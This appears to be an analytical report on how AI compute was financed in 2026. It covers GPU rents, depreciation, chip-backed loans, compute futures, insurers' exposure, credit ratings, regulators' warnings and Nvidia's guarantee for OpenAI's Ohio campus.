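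Rents rose further in autumn 2026 and then started to fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that B200 rents had risen 48% since late August, but that they fell 9% between early November and the end of the month, according to an index of completed deals. Rents for the H200, an H100 with more memory, fell 16% over the same weeks, and rents for the B300, an improved B200, were down 24% since mid-October. SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

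This was a fall from a very high level. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, still well above the range Nvidia had given in August. But more capacity was becoming available. The Information published *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* on 30 November, and three days later its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who had seen start-ups quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented.

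Resale prices would be a more direct test than rents, but they are harder to find. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data and a trading business called Compute Exchange, mentioned in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* selling certified refurbished chips, so a second-hand market exists. But *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), SemiAnalysis's July study of chip loans, found no good reference for what used chips are worth, so lenders mostly have to estimate it from the rent they expect the chips to earn.

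### What long contracts pay

Current rents are a poor guide to what a chip will earn over five years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what customers were paying for a megawatt of computing capacity under contracts of different lengths:

| Commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million | CoreWeave's new short contracts |
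| Three years | More than $20 million | The neocloud IREN's recent contracts |
| Five years or more | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | IREN's contracts with Microsoft and Nvidia |

The contracts cover different chips and were signed at different times, and the companies measure megawatts differently. Microsoft's $9.7 million is low partly because it signed in November 2025, when rents were near their lowest. Large, creditworthy customers also get a discount. But the differences are big enough to suggest that neither side expects short-term prices to last. Microsoft will pay IREN about $48 million a megawatt over five years. The data centre and chips cost $43 million to $45 million a megawatt before power, staff and interest, so much of IREN's profit depends on what they earn after the contract ends.

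Rents also fall in SemiAnalysis's own model. In July, Nishball and colleagues started with a one-year rent of $6.75 an hour for the GB300, a version of Blackwell, when a six-year fixed-price contract cost about $4 an hour. They reasoned that a neocloud renting the chip out a year at a time should average slightly more than $4, to compensate for the risk. Rents that start at $6.75 have to fall by 20% a year to average $4.15 over six years, which brings them to about $2.20 in the sixth year. So even analysts who were optimistic about chip values expected a chip's rent to fall by about two-thirds in five years.

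### Depreciation periods and Michael Burry's criticism

Depreciation is the yearly cost that a company records as its equipment loses value. If it buys $12 billion of servers and depreciates them evenly over four years, it records a cost of $3 billion a year. If it depreciates them over six years instead, the cost is $2 billion a year, so annual profit is $1 billion higher in each of the first four years and $2 billion lower in each of the last two, though the company spends the same cash either way.

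Several large owners of AI chips have lengthened these periods, according to their annual reports and CoreWeave's share prospectus:

| Company | Change for servers | From |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four years to six | July 2022 |
| Google | Four years to six | January 2023 |
| CoreWeave | Five years to six | January 2023 |
| Amazon | Five years to six | January 2024 |
| Amazon | Six years back to five, for some servers | January 2025 |
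| Meta | Five years to five and a half | January 2025 |

Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for equipment, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its own estimate in the same month and expected the change to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, criticized the longer depreciation periods in November 2025. He argued on X that Nvidia releases new products every two or three years, so companies buying more of its chips should not assume their equipment will last longer. He estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

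Nvidia replied in a note to analysts that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they stay useful, and that A100s were still heavily used and profitable. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that when a contract for some H100s ended, another customer rented them at 95% of the original price. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being worth much. For example, an airline may fly an old plane over a busy holiday even if the plane barely covers its costs.

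Burry was right that use alone proves little, but 2026 rents counter his argument better than Nvidia's reply did. An owner who can renew a three-year-old H100 at its original rent is making more than a tiny profit. CoreWeave has even renewed some A100s for three years at about the price of a typical one-year contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A six-year life looks reasonable for the H100 so far, though an exceptional shortage has helped.

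A chip that lasts six years can also be worth less during that time than the value in its owner's accounts. The next table assumes that rent falls 20% a year and that the chip earns nothing after the sixth year. The last column shows the debt in the worked example as a share of the equipment's price.

| End of year | Value in the accounts | Share of rent still to come | Debt owed |
|---|---|---|---|
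| 1 | 83% | 73% | 70% |
| 2 | 67% | 51% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 34% | 47% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 34% |
| 5 | 17% | 9% | 20% |

If the equipment was worth its purchase price at the start, the debt exceeds the equipment's remaining value from the second year on. Running costs would widen the gap, though it would be narrower if the chips kept earning into their eighth year. The lenders lose nothing while the customer keeps paying the agreed rent, but they rely more on the customer, and less on the chips, than the accounting value would suggest.

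### New chips and scarce power

Customers pay for the work that chips do, so a new generation that does the work more cheaply limits what they will pay for an old one. Temple 8, in *The Architecture of the Future*, puts the B200's output at about 12,300 tokens (short pieces of text) a second when running a language model, compared with about 3,000 for the H100. A B200 draws about 1.4 times as much power, so it does nearly three times as much work per watt. The comparison somewhat overstates the B200's advantage, because the B200 uses a less precise number format that the H100 does not support.

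Suppose a data centre has one megawatt of power and 480 chips, roughly the number of GB300s that a megawatt can run by SemiAnalysis's count. The chips rent for $4 an hour each, or $16.8 million a year. A new generation then arrives that does three times as much work per megawatt and rents for $24 million per megawatt a year. The old chips do a third of the work, so their owner can charge at most $8 million a year, or about $1.90 an hour for each chip.

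The new equipment costs $40 million, which comes to $9.8 million a year over five years at 7% interest. Power, staff and repairs cost $2 million a year in either case. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year:

| | Old chips before | Old chips after | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 16.8 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Running costs | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Cost of new equipment | 0 | 0 | −9.8 |
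| Left over | 14.8 | 6.0 | 12.2 |

If the owner has spare power, it can install the new chips alongside the old ones and keep earning $6 million a year from the old. If it has no spare power, it makes $6.2 million a year more by replacing the old chips, even though they are still profitable. A lender that had repossessed the old chips would then have to find another site for them, because the owner would keep them only if they brought it $12.2 million a year, which is more than their entire rent.

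The owner will keep its old chips if it cannot get new ones, which helps explain why H100s did so well in 2026. Replacing them is also not worthwhile if the new chips rent for less than about $14.6 million a megawatt. But at that point the old chips could rent for only about $1.16 an hour, so in a glut the owner would keep them but earn very little from them.

Whether power or chips will be scarcer is therefore one of the main uncertainties for lenders. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centres at an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses, all due in 2027, and expected about 50 gigawatts to be added that year. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thought about 25 gigawatts was more likely. If the higher forecast is right, chips may be harder to get than power, and there will be data-centre capacity to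 keep old ones running. If power runs short, owners will have more reason to replace old chips.

New generations of chips already affect market prices somewhat. Tunguz found that renting a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more than renting an H200 in November 2025, but $1.80 more by the spring of 2026. Rents for older chips were rising too, so the loss of value that Tunguz inferred from this gap was only relative to the B200. It becomes a loss in dollars once rents in general stop rising.

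Temple 8 argues that Blackwell chips hardly depreciate, because expensive memory keeps raising the cost of replacing them. This holds only if the replacement is the same model. If a newer model costs 50% more than the old chip did and does three times the work, the old chip is worth at most half its original price.

### Why customers fail when chips are worth least

If the same events cause customers to default and chips to lose value, a lender would seriously underestimate its expected loss by calculating it from the overall chance of default and the chips' average value.

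Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI business does well and a 20% chance of a slump. A customer has a 2% chance of defaulting in good times and a 30% chance in a slump. The chips would repay 95% of the debt in good times and 45% in a slump. On average, the customer has a 7.6% chance of defaulting and the chips would repay 85% of the debt, leaving 15% unpaid. A lender who multiplies these averages would expect to lose 7.6% × 15%, or about 1.1% of the loan.

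The right calculation takes each case separately:

0.8 × 2% × 5% + 0.2 × 30% × 55% = 3.4%

The expected loss is three times as large, because nearly four-fifths of defaults happen in the slump, when the chips are worth least. On an $8 billion loan, it is about $270 million instead of $91 million.

A fall in rents does not always mean that customers are in trouble. AI labs buy computing capacity, so if rents fall because Nvidia and its rivals have made many more chips, the labs' costs go down and their business may improve. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia may also leave more capacity for others.

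Even then, a lab that signed a five-year lease when rents were highest would be paying far more than a competitor that signed later. The lab might ask for a lower rent, and the lender would be in a weak position to refuse because any new tenant would pay only the lower market rate.

The worst case for lenders is a fall in demand. Labs and start-ups would earn less and lose investor funding, and the chips rented by those that failed would return to the market, lowering rents further. Neoclouds with short contracts would soon lose income. Nishball and colleagues report that banks want a project's cash flow to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments, and that they test this using Nvidia's guaranteed revenue where it exists. A neocloud without a guarantee might earn $100 million in rent, spend $20 million on running costs and owe $61.5 million in loan payments. Its cash flow would be 1.3 times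 its payments, but a 20% drop in rent would reduce it to $60 million, too little to pay in full.

### Futures on chip rents

Airlines use futures to fix the price of fuel in advance, and chip owners could do the same with rent. Suppose a neocloud rents out 10,000 H100s from month to month at $2.70 an hour and sells futures for next month at that price. If rents fall to $2, it loses about $5.1 million in income and gains about the same on the futures. A start-up that wanted to fix its computing costs could buy the futures.

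The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced two such contracts on 11 August, a day after Nvidia announced the financing platforms. One would track H100 rents and the other B200 rents, both using Silicon Data's indexes. Each contract would represent a month's rent. CME hoped to start trading them on 5 October.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, has twice delayed compute futures. It asked for public comments in August, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), and then extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to 정's *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* (2026). In November it decided to take at least another 60 days, so trading could not begin before 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026). The regulator worried that rents were too hard to observe and that a few large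 suppliers could manipulate them.

In *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, Bautzer (2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. But the CFTC's concern about prices was reasonable. In one week of October, advertised H100 rents were 29% higher than those in completed deals, so a futures contract could pay out very different amounts depending on which rents it tracked.

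Lenders would still face a good deal of risk even if the futures won approval. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that futures give poor protection if the index does not match the capacity someone uses. The six firms' platforms will probably buy mostly Vera Rubin and later chips, whose rents could fall while H100 rents held steady. A platform would also need protection for about five years, on tens of billions of dollars of equipment, in a market with no record of trading at that scale.

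Futures could create a new problem for a lender whose customer pays a fixed rent. If market rents rose, the lender would owe money on the futures immediately, but the customer's payments would stay the same. The lender needs a contract that pays out only if the customer has defaulted and rents have fallen. Nvidia's guarantees are closer to such a contract than anything CME has proposed.

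## Who would hold the debt

Lenders that cannot hedge the risk of falling rents need investors who will hold that risk for years. Life insurers, which invest people's retirement savings, are obvious candidates. Apollo owns the insurer Athene, KKR owns Global Atlantic, and Brookfield has its own insurance business. Blackstone manages money for other insurers, and its credit and insurance arm was the anchor investor in CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the loan.

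### From a retirement saver to a chip loan

A fixed annuity works like a savings certificate. Suppose a saver pays an insurer $100,000, and the insurer promises 5% a year for five years. At the end, the insurer will owe about $127,600, whatever happens to its investments. To earn more than 5%, it buys bonds, mortgages and private loans, and puts $2,000 into the debt of an SPV that leases chips to an AI lab. The SPV pays 7%, which is two percentage points more than the insurer owes the saver. That difference, $40 a year on the $2,000, has to cover the insurer's costs, its bad loans and its profit. If the insurer belongs to the firm that arranged the loan, the group may also earn fees.

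The saver loses nothing unless the insurer fails. In the earlier example of an AI slump, 30% of customers defaulted and lenders could not recover 55% of the defaulted debt from the chips, so they would lose 16.5% of everything they had lent. The insurer would lose $330 of its $2,000 in chip loans, which it could easily absorb if it had $8,000 of its own capital behind each $100,000 of savings. If it had put $20,000 into chip loans, it would lose $3,300, about 40% of its capital, when its other investments were probably falling too. The amount an insurer lends against AI can therefore matter more than the quality of any one loan.

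A pension fund might instead put the money in a BlackRock fund that buys the SPV's debt. Nobody has promised the pension fund a fixed return, so it bears any loss. Its members do too, unless their employer has promised them a fixed pension.

US life insurers' holdings of hard-to-sell private bonds had already reached $807 billion in 2025, according to Rosanes (2026) in *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*. If insurers bought a third of the $500 billion that Nvidia's partners hope to raise, those holdings would grow by about a fifth.

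If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) argues that private equity firms offload bad loans onto the life insurers they own, and that the guaranty funds amount to a bailout arranged in advance. The funds do give savers less reason to check what their insurer owns. But they commonly cover an annuity only up to a limit, often $250,000, and the insurer's owners lose their capital first. Other insurers then cover the cost through levies, and in many states they recover part of the money through lower taxes.

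### Long promises and short-lived equipment

An insurer that will pay pensions for 25 years wants debt that pays interest for 25 years, because it then knows what it will earn. It can accept debt that is hard to sell, since savers usually pay a penalty for withdrawing early. It also prefers investment-grade debt because US regulators make insurers hold more capital against lower-rated investments.

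Chip loans suit only some of what insurers owe. In the worked example of an $8 billion loan, lenders get the average dollar back after about 3.6 years. That suits an insurer with five-year annuities to repay, but one that owes someone an income for life would have to lend the money again several times, at interest rates it cannot know in advance. Debt on buildings is a better match for lifetime incomes, and bonds backed by data-centre property often have final maturities of 30 or 35 years.

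Lenders can deal with the chips' short life by not relying on what the chips will be worth when the lease ends. Suppose they required the SPV in the example to repay its whole loan within the five-year lease, and wanted the rent of $2.2 billion a year to be 1.3 times the loan payments. The SPV could then pay 2.2 ÷ 1.3 = $1.69 billion a year, which at 7% interest supports a loan of 1.69 × 4.10 = $6.9 billion. The owners would have to invest $3.1 billion instead of $2 billion and would want higher rent. In August 2026, the neocloud Lambda accepted this kind of repayment schedule on a $926 million loan that it will pay off by 2030.

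### Is compute an asset class?

Nvidia says its platforms will turn compute into "an investable asset class". Investors can treat assets as a class once their experience with some of them helps them judge others. The table compares compute with three kinds of equipment and property that lenders already know.

| | Compute | Aircraft | Fibre networks | Data-centre buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable contracts | Similar structures, but terms vary | Well-established leases | Many similar subscriptions | Long leases, but guarantees vary |
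| Price data | Rents for a few years, very few sale prices | Appraisals and decades of sales | Income per customer | Rents and property sales |
| Default history | Almost none | Decades of airline failures | The telecoms crash of the early 2000s | Little for AI campuses |
| Rating methods | New | Established | Established | Recent, and agencies disagree |
| Resale market | Tiny | Worldwide | Mostly whole networks | Depends on location and power |

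Compute does best on contracts, because other neoclouds have copied the structure of CoreWeave's loans, though the details still differ a good deal. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that works on these deals, warns that "you cannot rely on history" because such contracts barely existed two years earlier and have no market standard.

The firm's lawyers are particularly concerned that a customer may have the right not to pay if the service falls below an agreed standard, and that discounts for poor service can reduce income that looked guaranteed. Lenders can monitor the service and stop advancing money or demand early repayment if it gets worse.

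Prices are a weaker point. Several companies publish rents, and in August Silicon Data began estimating the value of used chips from the rent they should earn. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an investor's study of the market, argues that this is the value to someone who keeps the chips running, not what a lender would get by selling them. It cites estimates that a cluster two or three years old is worth 50% to 70% of its original price if it is sold while running, and perhaps 30% to 50% if it has to be dismantled in a distressed sale.

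Hardly any sales exist to check those estimates against. The broadest public record Data Gravity found covers 10,911 used units sold over three years for a total of $26.3 million, or about $2,400 each. That is a small fraction of the price of a new H100, so most of the units were probably much older or cheaper models. The record is therefore of little use to a lender with $8 billion of recent chips to sell.

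Data Gravity also searched CoreWeave's August 2026 loan agreement for the terms lenders normally use to value collateral, such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "loan-to-value", and found none. The lenders had instead tied the loan to the customers' payments and a depreciation schedule.

This kind of debt has almost no default history. CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices in October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), but a low price does not show how much lenders would recover in a default. The contracts that neoclouds signed in 2023 and 2024 begin to expire in 2027, and renewals will give lenders some evidence before any large default does.

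Many fibre networks built in the 1990s went bankrupt and sold for a small fraction of their cost. Lenders learned from those defaults to judge a network by its paying subscribers rather than its miles of cable. The cables lasted for decades, and later owners made money from them. Chips that sat idle for five years after a crash would be worth very little, so their lenders could not wait for demand to come back.

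On this evidence, compute is still becoming an asset class. Investors can compare contracts and track rental prices, but they cannot yet use past defaults to estimate losses or count on finding a buyer for the equipment. Every kind of lending, including aircraft finance, begins this way, but it is unusual to try to raise $500 billion at this stage.

### How agencies rate chip-backed debt

A rating agency has to decide who or what will repay the loan. *AI Credit*, a study by KBRA, one of the smaller American agencies, concludes that compute is "not a single credit category" because the source of repayment differs from deal to deal. Two SPVs that own identical chips could therefore deserve very different ratings.

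If the debt outlasts the contract, the agency also has to judge whether the same customer will extend, another will take its place, or the owner will have to install new chips. KBRA (2026) considers how long the chips can earn money more important here than how long they physically last.

The strongest deals avoid most of these questions because their ratings depend on the customer. Clifford Chance (2026), a separate briefing on data-centre bonds, says that the quality of the tenant and any guarantees limit how high the rating can be. CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan was rated four steps higher than its next one, and Friedman concludes in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that lenders rely mainly on contracts, with the chips as secondary protection.

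Nvidia's description of compute as an asset class is somewhat misleading. Of CoreWeave's loans, the one in August depended most on the chips. It got ratings below investment grade, so many insurers would not want much of it.

An SPV can get around this by dividing its debt into senior and junior parts, as the one buying Google's chips for Anthropic did. In the earlier example of a lab that failed after two years, the SPV owed $5.84 billion, and lenders recovered $3.97 billion from a new tenant and from eventually selling the chips. If senior lenders had held 68% of the debt, they would have recovered everything, and the junior lenders would have lost all their money. Insurers could buy the senior debt while private credit funds took the junior part for a higher return. But if the SPV never found another tenant, lenders would recover only $0.82 billion in total, and even the senior lenders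 would lose most of their money.

Rating agencies disagree even about data-centre buildings, which they have rated for longer. GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* counted 70 pieces of data-centre debt on S&P's list from 2020 to 2025, none of which S&P rated above A. Moody's and Fitch gave the top rating, triple-A, to part of a $1.4 billion deal by the data-centre company CloudHQ, while S&P rated only a lower-ranking part, at A. Borrowers choose and pay the agencies, so they have an obvious reason to pick the more generous ones.

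A famous guarantor can also make investors less careful than they should be. According to iTiger, Citigroup analysed three Fluidstack data-centre projects, all supported by Google's parent company, and found that their credit quality ranged from investment grade almost to junk because the terms of the support differed. Oracle is financially weaker than Google, but one of its projects got the highest rating Fitch has given in this market so far. Wallstreetcn's *Major Divergence in AI Data Center Bond Credit Quality* (2026) explains that Oracle had promised to pay rent from a fixed date even if the building was late.

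### Yields and issuance

Investors earn more interest lending against chips than buying ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating. The table uses a benchmark rate (SOFR) of 3.65%. Data Gravity reported the quotes used in the last row, and Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* gives Lambda's margin.

| Borrower | Customers | Moody's rating | Margin over SOFR | Approximate interest |
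|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | Meta | A3 | 2.25 points | 5.9% |
| Lambda, August 2026 | One investment-grade company | Baa2 | 3 points | 6.7% |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | Several, on contracts of about three years | Ba2 | 5.5 points | 9.2% |
| Small neoclouds | None with an investment-grade rating | None | 8 to 9 points | 12% |

Data Gravity estimates that the 2.25-point margin on CoreWeave's March loan was about twice the usual margin on single-A corporate debt. An insurer with $1 billion of the loan would earn about $11 million a year more than on similarly rated bonds. Some of the extra income compensates the insurer for the risk of a new kind of loan, and some for the difficulty of selling it.

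The margins on weaker loans look generous compared with the expected loss in the slump example. CoreWeave was paying a margin of 5.5 points in August, while the expected loss was 3.4% of the loan, or about 0.9 points a year over an average life of 3.6 years. But a lender would lose very little in good years and 16.5% of the loan in a slump, which equals three years of CoreWeave's margin.

Chip-backed lending grew sharply in 2026. CoreWeave's July 2025 loan, one of the larger ones that year, was for $2.6 billion. In 2026, CoreWeave, Lambda, the neocloud Nebius, the Valor fund and Broadcom's partners announced a combined $120 billion or so of chip financing, although the borrowers had not yet drawn all of it. About $97 billion of that was for equipment that Anthropic would rent, so an investor who bought a share of every deal would have relied on one customer for about four-fifths of the investment.

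Debt on buildings was also growing. By July, technology companies had raised about $90 billion in bonds for AI data centres through joint ventures, according to Wallstreetcn. Morgan Stanley expected $3.2 trillion of spending on data centres up to 2028, with $1.75 trillion coming from credit, including about $700 billion from private credit (Alternative Credit Investor's *Nvidia taps US alts giants for $500bn AI financing*). If the six platforms raised $500 billion by then, that would equal about 70% of the forecast private credit, which may be why they also plan to sell bonds to the public.

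### The case for investing

Fink told CNBC that BlackRock's deals with Nvidia would offer "high credit quality" and attractive yields to investors who are "overinvested in equities". Nobody can verify the credit quality until the six firms name their borrowers, but the better existing deals support his claim. In those deals, the customer has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, the loan shrinks every year, and the owners take the first losses. According to Data Gravity, CoreWeave's customers have also paid 15% to 25% of a contract's value at signing, which reduces how much CoreWeave has to borrow.

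Fink's second argument is right about the amount of risk but weaker on diversification. A saver who swaps Nvidia shares for chip-backed debt will lose less if AI disappoints, because lenders are paid before shareholders, but both investments depend on demand for AI. An investor who wanted protection from an AI slump would do better with debt unrelated to AI, even at a lower yield.

Chip loans could help protect some private credit funds that have lent heavily to software companies that AI may put out of business. Business development companies are American funds that lend mainly to medium-sized businesses. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that they had lent about $115 billion to software firms, a fifth of all their lending. If AI ruins some of those firms, the AI business is probably doing well enough for chip borrowers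 to repay. The protection is only partial, because a fund that loses half a software loan earns no extra interest on its chip loans to make up for it.

### Warnings from regulators and central banks

Officials became more worried during 2026, some more than others. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged in the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". They noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt prices, which suggests that lenders were less confident than shareholders. In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed private credit among the weaknesses that are growing but may be less urgent than others, such as high government debt.

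The BIS gave a much stronger warning in its annual report in June, saying that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis (Constantin, 2026). The warning didn't include an estimate of how likely a bust is. The BIS was also concerned that companies poorly disclose which assets they have pledged. If a borrower pledged the same chips to two lenders, both might count on a sale that could repay only one of them.

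Outsiders also struggle to see how much technology companies owe. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Eren, Krohn and Todorov, 2026) uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that are much like debt but mostly stay off the companies' balance sheets. Under American accounting rules, a company need not record a residual-value guarantee as a liability unless it will probably have to pay. Moody's has called the resulting disclosures "opaque", according to the bond-market publication IFR. Because the same few technology companies can back many different bonds, an insurer that owns several of these bonds may have more exposure to one company than it realises.

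The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American states coordinate their insurance rules, is reviewing insurers' data-centre debt and its ratings, according to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026). The review includes the tenants' finances, the exit clauses in leases and the builders' records of delays. Most of the ratings are private, and some buildings had investment-grade ratings before they were finished.

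Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own assessment by more than three steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer needs $1 of capital for every $100 of A-rated debt and $4.50 for every $100 of debt just below investment grade. If the NAIC downgraded a $1 billion holding from A to just below investment grade, the insurer would need $45 million of capital instead of $10 million. Several insurers might then try to sell similar debt at once, and few others could buy it.

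Some insurers reduce their capital needs by changing how they hold loans. An insurer that invests $100 million directly in a private credit fund needs a lot of capital, because it owns a share of the fund. If it invests the same $100 million through a "rated note feeder", it might instead hold $80 million of rated debt and a $20 million ownership stake. The debt requires less capital, even though the underlying loans are no safer. Moody's warned that the credit risk in these vehicles is untested, and the NAIC is examining them (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*).

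Insurers have also transferred long-term obligations to reinsurers abroad and to their own subsidiaries. *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) reports concerns that state regulators cannot see whether enough money backs those obligations. If so, the $807 billion figure may not fully show where the risk lies.

Banks are exposed to private credit through the credit lines they provide to vehicles that finance data centres, as Eren, Krohn and Todorov point out. Banks also try to pass some of their own risk to insurers. In October, Barclays was seeking default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026). The bank would pay a premium, and the insurers would cover some of its losses if borrowers defaulted. This would make Barclays safer as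 long as the insurers could pay, which depends partly on how much AI debt they already hold.

### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Insurers and pension funds can usually wait for their money, but private credit firms also raise money from individuals, who may not want to. Many funds for individuals limit withdrawals to about 5% of the fund each quarter. Suppose investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1.5 billion. The fund pays out $500 million, so each investor gets a third of what they asked for and has to wait three months to ask for the rest. Some will then ask for more than they need, expecting to get only part of it.

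The limit prevents a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but a fund that is repaying investors has less to lend. That could hurt CoreWeave and other borrowers whose loans outlast their customers' contracts, because they may need to refinance just as funds cut back on lending. In its April briefing on financial stability, the IMF advised authorities to monitor withdrawals from private credit funds and the funds' links with banks and other regulated firms (IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026)). It expected the strain to be worse if banks' own loans went bad at the same time.

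Chip loans have an advantage here because they are repaid quickly. The SPV in the worked example pays its lenders $1.60 billion a year on an $8 billion loan, or 20%. A fund that held only such loans could meet withdrawals of 5% a quarter in the first year without selling anything, if it made no new loans and its borrowers kept paying.

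## August 2026: the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

On 17 August, a week after announcing the six memorandums, Nvidia said it would guarantee up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI will rent. The guarantee is a final contract, legally separate from the memorandums, and covers the site rather than the compute. OpenAI will need money for both, and the six firms could provide some of the money for the compute.

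SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the campus. A company in the OpenAI group is taking 20-year leases on about 4.25 gigawatts of "IT load", the electricity the computers draw, excluding cooling. Its parent guarantees the rent, and Nvidia backs that guarantee. OpenAI may eventually take about 8 gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia can choose whether to support the other 3.8 gigawatts or so.

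In return, the site will host only Nvidia equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). Nvidia will therefore own shares in both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI, as SoftBank already does.

*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the July talks were about a guarantee of up to $250 billion. The August cap of $105 billion is lower mainly because it covers less of the campus. The July figure works out at $25 billion a gigawatt if it applied to the whole 10-gigawatt campus, or $31 billion if it applied only to OpenAI's 8 gigawatts. The August cap is just under $25 billion a gigawatt. If Nvidia supports the rest of OpenAI's capacity at the same rate, its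 total exposure could reach about $200 billion.

### What the guarantee covers

Dina concluded that Nvidia was backing the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. But Nvidia's quarterly report describes the guarantees as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments". The contract, which Nvidia published with some terms blacked out, is titled "Residual Value Guaranty" and sets a guaranteed minimum value based on the costs of the data centres, power and transmission. These descriptions are compatible because SB Energy can claim only after OpenAI defaults, and the guaranteed value limits how much it can claim.

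Each guarantee ends with its lease, so if OpenAI pays for all 20 years, Nvidia owes nothing, even if the buildings are then worthless. Nvidia's promise is therefore more like Broadcom's, which takes effect when a customer stops paying, than Meta's at Hyperion, which applies when Meta leaves.

Nvidia's exposure will build gradually because the campus has nine phases, and the guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in its fiscal year 2029, which starts at the end of January 2028. The exposure on each phase then falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

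If the nine guarantees start at $11.7 billion each, one begins every four months, and each falls by an equal amount every year, the earlier ones would have fallen by a total of $7 billion by the time the last one begins. Nvidia's exposure would therefore peak at about $98 billion and fall to about $46 billion ten years later. In practice, the exposure may fall more slowly at first, as mortgage debt does.

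SB Energy and its lenders carry most of the construction risk, because Nvidia does not have to cover a building's lost value until the building is ready for service. The contract also defines a payment for termination before then, but Nvidia blacked out the amount and conditions.

A guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating or provides a bank guarantee or similar security. Nvidia therefore bears the risk as long as OpenAI is a weak borrower. According to the contract, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee. This wording is common in guarantees, but it is probably true here because few landlords would build on this scale for a tenant with OpenAI's credit.

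### If OpenAI stops paying

If OpenAI misses a payment, the landlord must tell Nvidia, which can pay on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease going. If nobody pays in time, or if OpenAI becomes insolvent, the landlord can call on the guarantee once it has the right to end the lease and intends to do so. Nvidia then gets some time to check the claim and choose what to do:

| Nvidia's choice | What happens | Likely cost to Nvidia |
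|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it picks, becomes the tenant | The rent, less any income from subletting |
| Find a new tenant | The landlord tries to rent out the building | Any remaining shortfall |
| Sell | The landlord puts the property on the market | Any remaining shortfall |
| Let the lease end | The landlord takes the building back | A payment on undisclosed terms |
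| Wait | Nvidia has up to a year to pick one of the other options | Some of the site's costs in the meantime |

Dina says SB Energy must follow a fixed order: it must first try to find a tenant at the same rent, then try to sell, and Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall. The published contract gives Nvidia more choice. The landlord must also use OpenAI's security deposit and any debt reserve to cover unpaid costs before asking Nvidia to pay them. While it claims on the guarantee, it must pursue OpenAI's parent and insurers.

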